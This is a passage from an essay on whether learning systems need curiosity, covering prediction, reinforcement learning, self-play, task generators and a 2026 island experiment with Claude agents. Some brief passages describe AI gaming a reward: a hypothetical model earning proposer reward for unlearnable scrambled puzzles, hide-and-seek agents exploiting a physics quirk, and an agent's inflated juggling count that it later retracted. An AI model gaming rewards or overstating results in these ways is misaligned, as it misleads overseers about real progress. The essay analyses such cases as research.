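Researchers have had trouble reproducing this. In Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for computer resources and evolved parasites and defences against them, but such worlds eventually produced little that was new. Wang and colleagues describe a more promising experiment, in which mazes evolved alongside the robots that solved them. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The mazes became more complex and diverse without any archive or measure of novelty, which suggests that an artificial system doesn't always need a reward for novelty either.

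There is a good case for calling evolution a learner. If a variant makes up a share $p_i$ of a population and leaves $f_i$ offspring on average, its share in the next generation is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}.$$

Selection has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If a variant makes up 10 per cent of a population and its members each leave three times as many offspring as the others, its share will rise to 25 per cent in the next generation. Similarly, someone who gives a theory a 10 per cent chance, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, should raise that chance to 25 per cent. In this sense a population accumulates knowledge about what works, and mutation supplies new possibilities to test.

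Evolution can't choose its experiences and doesn't set itself goals, so it wouldn't meet the definition of an open-ended learner that Sigaud and colleagues propose. It is a counterexample to the claim that every open-ended process needs a motive. But it is much weaker evidence about whether a single agent needs one to learn within its own lifetime, especially since many animals evolved curiosity.

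## Learning by prediction from data that others collected

A language model doesn't choose what it learns from either. In the first phase of its training, it learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote and engineers collected, and it gets no reward for finding things out. Yet models that start this way can write software, translate and prove theorems, which seriously challenges the idea that broad learning requires curiosity.

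### How prediction differs from curiosity

Self-supervised prediction needs no human labels because the correct answers are already in the data. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes the general method. A procedure splits each piece of data into an input and a target, and training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ so that it predicts the target from the input. With text, the input is the words so far and the target is the next word. With a photograph, the procedure might hide a bicycle's front wheel, and the network has to predict it from the rest of the picture.

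For a text of $T$ words, the training loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A word the model gave a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits to the sum, and a word it gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit. Training changes the weights to reduce the average.

Predicting the next word across enough varied text takes many abilities. To predict the word after "the capital of Peru is", a model needs to know the capital. Being able to add helps it predict what follows "17 + 26 =", and keeping track of the clues helps it predict the last chapter of a detective story. Nobody has to write a separate reward for each ability, because the text already contains examples of people using it.

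A curiosity reward can use almost the same formula. The bonus that Dai and colleagues gave language models for improbable wording is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1},q),$$

where $o$ is the model's own answer to a question $q$. In self-supervised prediction, the text stays the same and the model changes to make the number smaller. With the bonus, the model earns more by writing text that makes the number larger. A robot rewarded for prediction error likewise seeks out whatever it predicts badly.

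A pure predictor doesn't choose its data, so it can't get stuck seeking out a noisy television, but it also can't skip any noise in the data it is given. If nine-tenths of that data were static, nine-tenths of its training would be on static. Dupoux and colleagues point out that such learners may fail to learn anything useful from noisy or irrelevant data unless something guides the selection.

Fixed data also limit how much there is to learn. If the text comes from a distribution $D$, the expected loss has two parts:

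$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(x)\big] = H(D) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\Vert\,p_\theta).$$

A model's prediction error has two parts. The first comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training can remove. The second is what the model still has to learn, and once it reaches zero, the model has nothing more to learn from that text. Hughes and colleagues excluded the foundation models of 2024 from their definition of open-endedness for much the same reason. More text lets the model keep learning for longer, but somebody has to find that text.

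### From prediction to new mathematics

Developers usually follow prediction with reinforcement learning. For problems with checkable answers, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\ o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(o,a)\big],$$

where $a$ is the reference answer to question $q$, $o$ is the model's answer and $r$ is the score from an automatic check. Nothing in this formula rewards novelty or information.

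Prediction makes this kind of training possible, because a model trained to predict thousands of solutions already uses some methods that work, and the reward can make those more common. A network with random weights would have as little chance of earning a reward as the learner at the 20-choice lock.

The model still learns nothing from the reward if the problems are too easy or too hard. In a common method that Dai and colleagues describe, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training favours answers with higher scores. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every answer scores zero.

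Training for correctness alone can also stall for lack of variety. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that the benefits of such training often diminish over time, and that performance may level off or fall. To counter this, it adds a term based on entropy that encourages the model to explore when it is uncertain. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* likewise concludes that deliberate exploration could find behaviour that ordinary sampling would be unlikely to produce. These results come from particular models and sets of problems, and they don't establish a limit on what rewarding correct answers can achieve.

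By 2026, language models were producing new knowledge. The most famous example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of a particular function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2 per cent of these zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians had previously shown this for at least 41.6 per cent.

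On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independently written programs had checked the proof, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors.

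Alpöge gave much of the direction. He had found a simpler setting where two quite different ideas worked well together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then did much of the technical work, including some in a part of number theory that Alpöge says he has not mastered. For example, the proof required applying a construction repeatedly, and Claude proposed doing so about $\sqrt{X}$ times for a sum of length $X$, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. By his account, Claude was far ahead of him towards the end.

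*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months in which AI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once. Only that March, Dupoux and colleagues had listed the concern that language models can't learn things beyond current human knowledge because they don't interact with an environment. The proofs are strong evidence against such a limit in mathematics. But they don't show that passive prediction is enough by itself, because Claude could act and see the results. In the August project, it ran 2,400 commands and tested its ideas numerically against known zeros.

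If Claude's developers used only prediction and rewards for success, these results would show that a system can make major discoveries without a built-in drive. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because laboratories don't publish their full training methods. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, describes their training data as a "proprietary mix". Dai and colleagues published their curiosity bonus in 2025, so any laboratory could have used it or something similar. Without the details, nobody outside the company can remove the bonus, if there is one, and retrain the model.

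### Borrowed curiosity

Even if Claude's training contained no such bonus, curiosity may still have played a part through the people involved. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that training on a fixed dataset assumes somebody has already solved the problem of collecting it. They add that the dataset is always incomplete and becomes outdated as the world changes. In their example, developers notice that a virtual assistant knows little about song lyrics and use a program to gather lyrics from the web. The assistant learns by prediction, but the developers found the gap and decided to fill it.

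Letting a model learn from its own interactions doesn't necessarily solve this. Jiang and colleagues imagine that the assistant also shops online and happens to find good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages and gets better at using them, until it never visits any other site. It has reached a fixed point, where retraining on the data it collects leaves its behaviour unchanged. Escaping this requires seeking out data from which the model would learn more. They conclude that increasingly general intelligence requires open-ended exploration, though they say human experts could do part of it.

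People also chose the mathematical problems. Alpöge had hoped to work on the Riemann hypothesis since his student days. He also used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra, and credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting that problem (Fortune, 2026). People also decide what happens to a discovery afterwards. According to Dupoux and colleagues, AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, so a model that finds a proof will not build on it later unless the proof goes into its notes or another model's training data.

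The August project is harder to explain as borrowed curiosity. Jarred Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 copies of Claude then worked for a day and a half while he sent messages such as "keep going". The copies found a result that nobody had asked for. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) that the work showed AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

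Sumner still supplied the topic and much of the persistence, but a program could have sent the same encouragement, so this isn't evidence that the system needed a curious person at that stage. A program might also supply new problems, as in systems that generate their own tasks. Whether a model would choose to investigate anything without a task is a separate question.

Some habits of investigation may also come from the training text. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert. In each episode, five variables affected one another in a new way. The expert first changed each variable to see its effects, then used what it had learned to make a particular variable as large as possible. The fourth variable never affected the fifth in the training examples, even indirectly, but it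 did in the tests. The agents discovered this by experiment and earned close to the highest possible reward.

In a harder version, only five of ten variables mattered, and a cue showed which five. The agents learned to experiment on just those five, even when they had never seen the expert investigate that combination. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. After reading a few examples of experiments with explanations, it could apply the same strategy to new cases.

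This answers the common objection that a learner can't distinguish causes from correlations just by watching. A learner can find out how to do its own experiments by watching other people's, and it needs no reward for gaining information to copy them. But the expert had already decided that experiments were worth doing, and the agents had a set period in which to do them. The study doesn't show that an imitator would invent a new kind of experiment when the old kind stopped working.

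The argument that learning by prediction relies on other people's curiosity is therefore a strong account of where the data came from. It is weaker as an argument that curiosity is necessary, because the people who supply data and problems may have other motives. The developers who gather song lyrics, for example, may just want to please their customers. Someone or something has to choose useful data for the system, but an ordinary goal can also motivate that choice.

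### A controller for learning

Dupoux and colleagues want the learner to make these choices itself. They call learning from observation System A and learning from action System B. System A has no built-in way to decide what data to acquire next, while System B can seek out data but often needs a huge number of attempts to learn even a simple task. System A can give System B a model of the world to plan with, and System B can move a camera or handle an object to get better data for System A.

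Today, engineers decide when each kind of learning happens. They train a language model to predict text, then train it by reinforcement. A toddler with a new toy switches freely between trying it out, watching another child and listening to an adult. Dupoux and colleagues propose a third component, System M, to do this switching. It monitors a few summary signals and opens or closes the connections between the sensors, the memory and the other two systems. For example, it could respond to high uncertainty by letting System B explore, or shut off the sensors during rest so that both systems can learn from memories.

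They group its signals into three kinds, with examples from people and animals.

| Kind of signal | Examples | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (about the learner's own knowledge) | Uncertainty, surprise, learning gain | Explore, or ask for help |
| Species-specific | Faces, direct gaze, looming objects | Pay attention, or freeze |
| Somatic (from the body) | Hunger, pain, tiredness | Look for food, drop a plan, or rest |

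In current AI, Dupoux and colleagues write, "System M is implemented through humans". In their design, it would instead follow rules that stay fixed throughout the learner's life. An outer process modelled on evolution would set those rules and the starting state of the other two systems, then keep the versions that scored best over a whole life on a fitness measure that people wrote. This resembles the search for reward functions by Singh and colleagues, but on a much larger scale. Each life provides only one data point, so the search might need millions of simulated lives. Dupoux and colleagues present the design as a sketch, without an experiment to test it, and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away.

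Only some of these signals are intrinsic motivations. A rule that sends the learner towards whatever it is learning fastest is one, even if System M never adds anything to a reward. Hunger is not, because it serves the body's needs rather than learning. Surprise counts only if it makes the learner seek out more unexpected events, not if it just makes the learner adjust its model more after one. An infant's attraction to faces is a borderline case, because it selects useful data whether or not the infant is still learning much from faces.

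Dupoux and colleagues treat intrinsic motivation as one of several parts of System M. Their argument supports requiring some way to choose data and switch between kinds of learning, which is weaker than requiring curiosity. For example, a controller could have a language model study whatever its users asked about most often, and stop when the users stopped complaining. This controller would do part of System M's job without rewarding learning for its own sake, but it would not have the model study any subject that users had never thought to ask about.

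## Self-play and automatically generated tasks

A learner can also get suitable problems from an opponent, without anyone choosing them. In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself. Suppose a chess program beats a beginner 99 per cent of the time. Ignoring draws, the result of each game carries only about 0.08 bits of information, because the program could have predicted it. Losing almost every game to a grandmaster would be just as uninformative. Against an equal, each result carries 1 bit, and a slightly better move can turn a loss into a win. When the program improves, so does its copy, and the games get harder at a pace the program can manage.

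### AlphaZero and the limits of one game

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used this method to train AlphaZero. They gave it the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights. The network looks at a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the final result. AlphaZero then repeats these steps:

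1. It plays both sides of a game. Before each move, it searches possible continuations and turns the results into improved move probabilities, $\pi_a$.
2. It scores the finished game as $z=1$ for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce $(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$, plus a small penalty for large weights. This brings the prediction closer to the result and the network's first guesses closer to the moves that the search preferred.
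4. It plays the next games with the updated network.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It discovered the 12 most popular human openings by itself.

AlphaZero had no curiosity reward. It did explore, because its search favoured moves it had tried less often and Silver and colleagues added noise to the move probabilities. But this exploration was only a means of finding winning moves.

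Self-play supplied AlphaZero with new opponents but not new games. Silver and colleagues had to train a separate version for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess or shogi can't play Go well. Many experts believe that chess ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program that played perfectly would have nothing more to learn from its copies, just as the program that has mastered noughts and crosses has nothing more to learn from its own.

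### Hide-and-seek

A game gives players more to discover if it takes place in a world with objects they can use. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, two ramps and up to nine movable boxes. Each team had one to three players, who could grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders earned a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers couldn't move and neither team earned rewards.

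No reward depended on touching the boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
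| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each strategy gave the other team a new problem. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Surfing was possible only because a quirk in the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box under its feet.

They also trained agents in a similar arena with a novelty reward and no game. An agent rewarded for putting boxes in rarely visited positions moved them a lot. When the reward also took account of the boxes' rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less. Random network distillation, which is meant for complex observations, did only slightly better than visit counts when both used everything the agents could observe. The novelty reward therefore depended on a designer choosing which differences mattered, much as novelty search does. In the game, boxes mattered without that help because they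 block the seekers' view.

This is good evidence that competition can outperform a novelty reward in a complex world. But how far boxes move is a crude measure of skill, and Baker and colleagues didn't test rewards for learning progress or empowerment. The results were less clear when they retrained the agents on five other tasks. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than the alternatives on three of them. But they were slightly worse than agents trained for novelty at keeping track of hidden boxes, and they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training. The hiders had already built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, so their skill was apparently tied closely to hide-and-seek.

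Hide-and-seek also has a limited number of useful strategies. Baker and colleagues think their agents probably wouldn't get past the six stages without changes to the environment.

### XLand and AdA

Generating the games too can overcome the limits of a single game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program creates the landscape and gives each player a goal. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent without being seen. XLand has more than $10^{16}$ possible landscapes of one moderate size and more than $10^{37}$ possible two-player games.

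Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent at any given time, so a filter ran each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with random actions. It accepted the task if the agent did clearly better than random actions but rarely did very well, and if random actions scored badly. With example thresholds from Stooke and colleagues, the agent would have to beat random actions by at least 2 points every time but never score more than 450 out of 900. The thresholds changed during training, as agents in a population copied the settings of more successful ones.

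In one test, removing the filter cut a measure of the agents' performance on harder tasks by about 65 per cent.

XLand did have built-in drives, however. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the one before. The first two generations had a special reward to encourage exploration. An agent earned it by achieving its goal, undoing what it had done, and achieving the goal again. This is close to a reward for control, because the agent has to show that it can switch a condition on and off. Early agents trained with both this reward and the filter earned some reward on 84 per cent of test tasks, while agents trained with neither learned nothing useful.

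The final generation earned some reward on every test task that a person could have solved. Its agents also seemed to experiment. In one task, an agent had to put a purple cube between a yellow cube and a black one, keeping the outer two apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute and stopped when it found the right arrangement, although its observations didn't include its reward. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may play with objects by default when it has no clear way to proceed.

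The later agent, AdA, gives better evidence about exploration because it trained without a special exploration reward. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team describes it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The new version of XLand added rules that could be hidden from the agent. For example, bringing a yellow sphere to a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The team sampled 25 billion training tasks from over $10^{40}$ possible ones.

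During training, AdA had up to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world reset between attempts, but AdA kept its memory, so it could get more reward by using an early attempt to discover a hidden rule and later ones to exploit it. An agent choosing between a familiar option and a new one has the same reason to explore.

The team then fixed AdA's network weights and gave it 1,000 new tasks. With extra attempts, its scores improved on more than 80 per cent of them. In one hand-made task, it tried different pairs of objects until it found the right pair, and got faster at combining them on later attempts. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved over successive attempts about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag. It failed at some tasks that people could do, such as using one object to move another, which it had rarely needed to do in training.

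AdA shows that ordinary reward can teach an agent to explore on a much larger scale than a few levers or a small grid. But AdA explored only to achieve goals it was given, and it began each task with an empty memory.

Task selection still mattered. AdA did much worse when it trained on randomly picked tasks, although the team ran only one agent per condition. The best method kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An impossible task has no regret, because no agent could score higher. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the team tried substitutes for regret, including the agent's errors in predicting its future reward and what would happen next. They cite Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curiosity for the idea of scoring tasks this way.

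### Alice and Bob

A task generator can also learn to set better tasks. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split an agent into two parts, called Alice and Bob, that take turns to control the same body. Alice does something, such as turning on a light and opening a door, and then stops. Bob has to undo it or, in another version, repeat it from the same starting point. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

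$$R_A = \gamma\max(0,\,t_B-t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma t_B,$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant here, not a discount. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob needs 20, Alice earns $15\gamma$ and Bob earns $-20\gamma$. Once Bob can do the task in 5 steps, Alice earns nothing from it and has to find another.

If Bob fails, $t_B$ is the time left when Alice stopped. With a limit of 80 steps, a 5-step task that Bob can't do earns Alice $70\gamma$, a 30-step task earns $20\gamma$ and a 50-step task earns nothing. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest tasks that Bob can't yet do, which are usually the ones he is closest to learning.

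Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested this as preparation for other tasks. In a simulated valley, where a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to escape, self-play worked about as well as two leading exploration bonuses. In part of the strategy game StarCraft, it did better than a bonus based on visit counts. These comparisons don't count the time Alice and Bob spent playing, so they show that self-play reduced the practice needed on the final task, but not that it reduced total practice. In a simple corridor, replacing Alice's choices with random movements helped Bob at first but hindered Bob later, because random movements rarely went far.

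Alice's incentive to set new tasks can disappear. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that if neither Alice nor Bob can improve further in a small, predictable world, Bob must know the quickest way from any situation to any other. Alice's reward is then always zero.

### Absolute Zero

Computer programs offer a far larger supply of tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on programming puzzles that the models wrote themselves. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. Training for the first two kinds of puzzle works like this:

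1. The model sees some of its earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input that are meant to be different.
2. A computer runs the program twice. It rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses forbidden software packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the puzzle.
3. The model tries the puzzle several times to estimate how hard it is, which determines its reward for proposing it.
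4. The model solves a batch of puzzles, and the computer checks its answers by running code. A correct answer earns 1.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both proposing and solving.

For the third kind of puzzle, the model writes new inputs for an existing program, and the computer runs the program to get the outputs. To solve the puzzle, the model writes its own program after seeing half of these examples, and the computer tests that program on the other half.

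If $\bar r$ is the model's success rate on a puzzle, the reward for proposing it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

| Success rate | Reward for proposing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |

Harder puzzles earn a higher reward only if the model solves them at least once, so proposing an almost impossible puzzle usually earns nothing. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the model makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, this is about 0.07 for $p=0.01$, 0.65 for $p=0.25$ and 0.50 for $p=0.5$. The expected reward is then highest for puzzles that the model solves about a quarter of the time.

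The formula measures difficulty, although Zhao and colleagues say that the model proposes tasks to maximise "its own learning progress". A program could scramble its input so thoroughly that the model can only guess which of four numbers will come out. It would still pass the checks, because it always gives the same answer for the same input. The model would be right about a quarter of the time and could keep earning a reward of about 0.65 for such puzzles without getting better at them. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem, and a reward for improvement would avoid it.

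The training still raised the average score of a code-specialised model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent on standard coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. Nearly all the tests differed in kind from the puzzles. But the "zero" in the name refers only to the training problems, as the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. For a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, training on problems from people worked slightly better than training on problems it had generated itself.

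Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using a general model of the same size that started at 39.8 per cent.

| Version | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Full method | 46.8% |
| No training for proposing puzzles | 45.4% |
| No earlier puzzles shown when proposing | 43.8% |
| Only puzzles about predicting outputs | 43.3% |

The reward for proposing learnable puzzles added only 1.4 points, while showing the model what it had already written, so that it could write something different, added 3 points. Most of the gain remained when the model received no reward at all for proposing puzzles, so this kind of drive was not essential to improvement over one training run.

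### Plateaus and collapse

A system that improves during one run may not be able to keep improving, and the later evidence on this is mostly discouraging. In *Absolute Zero*, a 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off on tasks similar to the puzzles it generated, while larger models were still improving after 200 training steps. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, found that smaller models usually peaked around the third round of self-play. One model was still improving after five rounds, which the paper attributes to its greater capacity. Unlike *Absolute Zero*, *Tool-R0* also found that the task generator had to keep learning for the gains to continue.

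*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing self-play methods for language models do not sustain learning over long periods. Most reward a problem based only on how often the solver succeeds, and the quality of the problems falls as training goes on. A problem can have the right success rate because it is badly worded or needlessly complicated.

Lack of variety is another cause. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes generators that return to old kinds of problem after a few rounds, or change the wording while testing the same skills. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that problems stopped becoming more varied early in training, at about the point where solvers had leveled off in earlier work. Keeping the problems varied raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of 4.4 points.

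These plateaus occur because the generator stops finding useful tasks. Possible tasks can't have run out, since a model could write endless programs or mathematics problems. Hide-and-seek had the opposite limitation, because its players kept creating new problems for each other until few more were possible in the arena.

Changing the generator's reward may not be enough to prevent this. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separated the reward from the gate, the check that decides which proposed tasks the model trains on. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward the researchers tried, even one that only rewarded answers for agreeing with each other. No reward kept training stable without the gate. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes more broadly that self-play tends to collapse unless something controls the training tasks and ties the rewards to reality.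 *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) follows this approach by keeping only valid and informative problems. However, a system with a perfect gate could still train on the same few kinds of problem forever, so stability doesn't guarantee continued improvement.

### Whether the drive has disappeared or moved

Self-play seems to have replaced curiosity most fully in AlphaZero and hide-and-seek. Neither system has a procedure for finding learnable problems. The problems stay at a suitable level because the opponents learn too, and the agents are rewarded only for doing well in the game. These systems are counterexamples to the claim that a learner can't acquire a long series of new skills without a built-in drive to do so, although the game limited the skills that each system could learn.

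In systems that generate tasks, the drive to learn has mostly moved into the process that chooses them. Alice earns a reward for finding what Bob can't yet do, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues explicitly present this as intrinsic motivation. Absolute Zero's reward for proposing puzzles has the same purpose, and Zhao and colleagues credit the earlier work with a similar reward. In XLand, AdA's training and POET's evolving obstacle courses, a separate procedure chooses the tasks. All of these systems favour tasks the learner can learn from, much as a robot does when it uses learning progress to choose what to practise.

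One reply is that the solver has no such goal. Bob is rewarded for finishing quickly and AdA for achieving the goals it is given. A pupil who isn't curious about a subject can likewise learn a great deal from a teacher who picks good exercises. In practice, this means an engineer can discard Alice after training and keep Bob, who has the skills but no reward for seeking out new ones.

The reply is weaker for Absolute Zero, where the same network proposes and solves the puzzles. Rewarding it for proposing learnable problems changes the weights it uses for everything else, so it might acquire a more general tendency to look for them. Researchers could test this by comparing it with Zhao and colleagues' version that wasn't trained to propose puzzles. They could give both models time with no assigned task and see whether the one trained to propose puzzles was more likely to set itself new problems.

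## Language-model agents left without a task

Some researchers have already run language models without a task, though not to compare those two versions. For *Is this machine playing?*, Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT had a language model control a simulated body on an island for 30 hours. The model had no task or reward and its weights stayed fixed, so any curiosity it showed must have come from its earlier training or from the researchers' instructions.

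### Thirty hours on an island

The main experiment used Claude Code, a coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. Thirteen copies each had their own identical island with twelve small cubes, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms, the tallest called the Spire. Each agent received a text description of every object and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. A hidden feature made new cubes appear when an agent threw the rock hard enough.

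Every hour, the researchers put the objects back and cleared the agent's working memory. The agent kept only a folder of files, including a diary of events and a notebook for facts and techniques.

The agents built towers, climbed platforms, arranged cubes into clocks and constellations, and played versions of basketball and bowling with the ring and the rock. Eight of the 13 reached the Spire, one in its second hour and another in its thirtieth. All 13 started in the same way but soon diverged. Agent 12 made a new picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

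Some agents set themselves standards and kept to them. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes and counted 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. It then concluded that this was impossible, because a thrown cube takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The program had grabbed each cube again before it got out of reach. The agent withdrew its claim, lengthened the pause between throws and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

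Cloos and colleagues used language models to score the agents' behaviour. One model labelled each stretch of an agent's record from a fixed list of activities. Another looked for episodes of play and rated each from 0 to 100 on four features: self-imposed rules, returning to an activity in a changed form, make-believe, and readiness to change a goal. For example, someone who just moves a ball towards a target would score 0 for self-imposed rules, while someone who insists on exactly three bounces first would score 50.

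Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times as many points on each feature as Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But these totals sum the scores of all an agent's episodes, so an agent that did more would have a higher total even if each episode was no more playful.

### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything in the 30 hours by giving them four goals, with an hour for each on a fresh island. They compared these agents with 13 newcomers that used the same model but had empty notebooks.

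| Result | Newcomers | After 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 2 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Most such towers built by one agent | 6 | 16 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | More than half | 3 of 13 |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers, so an agent had to know the trick with the rock to build more. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. On the fourth goal, building the tallest possible tower, the two groups did about equally well, though two of the experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

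The groups differed only in the files the agents had written, so any learning had to be in those files. Cloos and colleagues tested this by erasing every mention of one idea from an agent's files, then running the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal.

Agent 2 built six towers on average with its notes intact, but only two without its notes on making cubes with the rock. Its scores on the other goals didn't change. Agent 7 had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Without that belief, it built taller towers. Agent 1 had learned to throw blocks while jumping. Without this technique, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. However, it got more objects onto the Spire in an hour, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

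These edits are good evidence that particular notes caused particular successes and failures. But the researchers chose the three agents specifically for these edits, so the results don't show how often an agent's notes help or harm it.

The jumping technique is also the best example of discovery. Agent 1 threw a block upwards during a jump, expecting it to reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32. The agent guessed that the block had picked up some of its own upward speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go lower than one made standing still. When the agent tried this, the block reached 16.3, compared with 19.6 from a standing throw. The guess was right, since the simulator gives a thrown object 35 per cent of the thrower's velocity. The researchers hadn't known this, because another AI model had added the rule when it wrote the island's code. Six of the 13 agents discovered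 the rule.

The experiment did not test whether the activity had to be self-chosen. A third group could have spent 30 hours on assigned exercises, such as stacking, climbing and throwing. If those agents had done as well in the tests, the benefit would have come from practice, regardless of who chose it.

### Encouragement from the researchers

The agents had no task, but each agent's folder contained a file called SOUL.md, which described the agent as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring. This description resembles a built-in drive written in English. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) does the same more openly, with a prompt that calls the model a "general curious agent" and asks it to try all the available actions.

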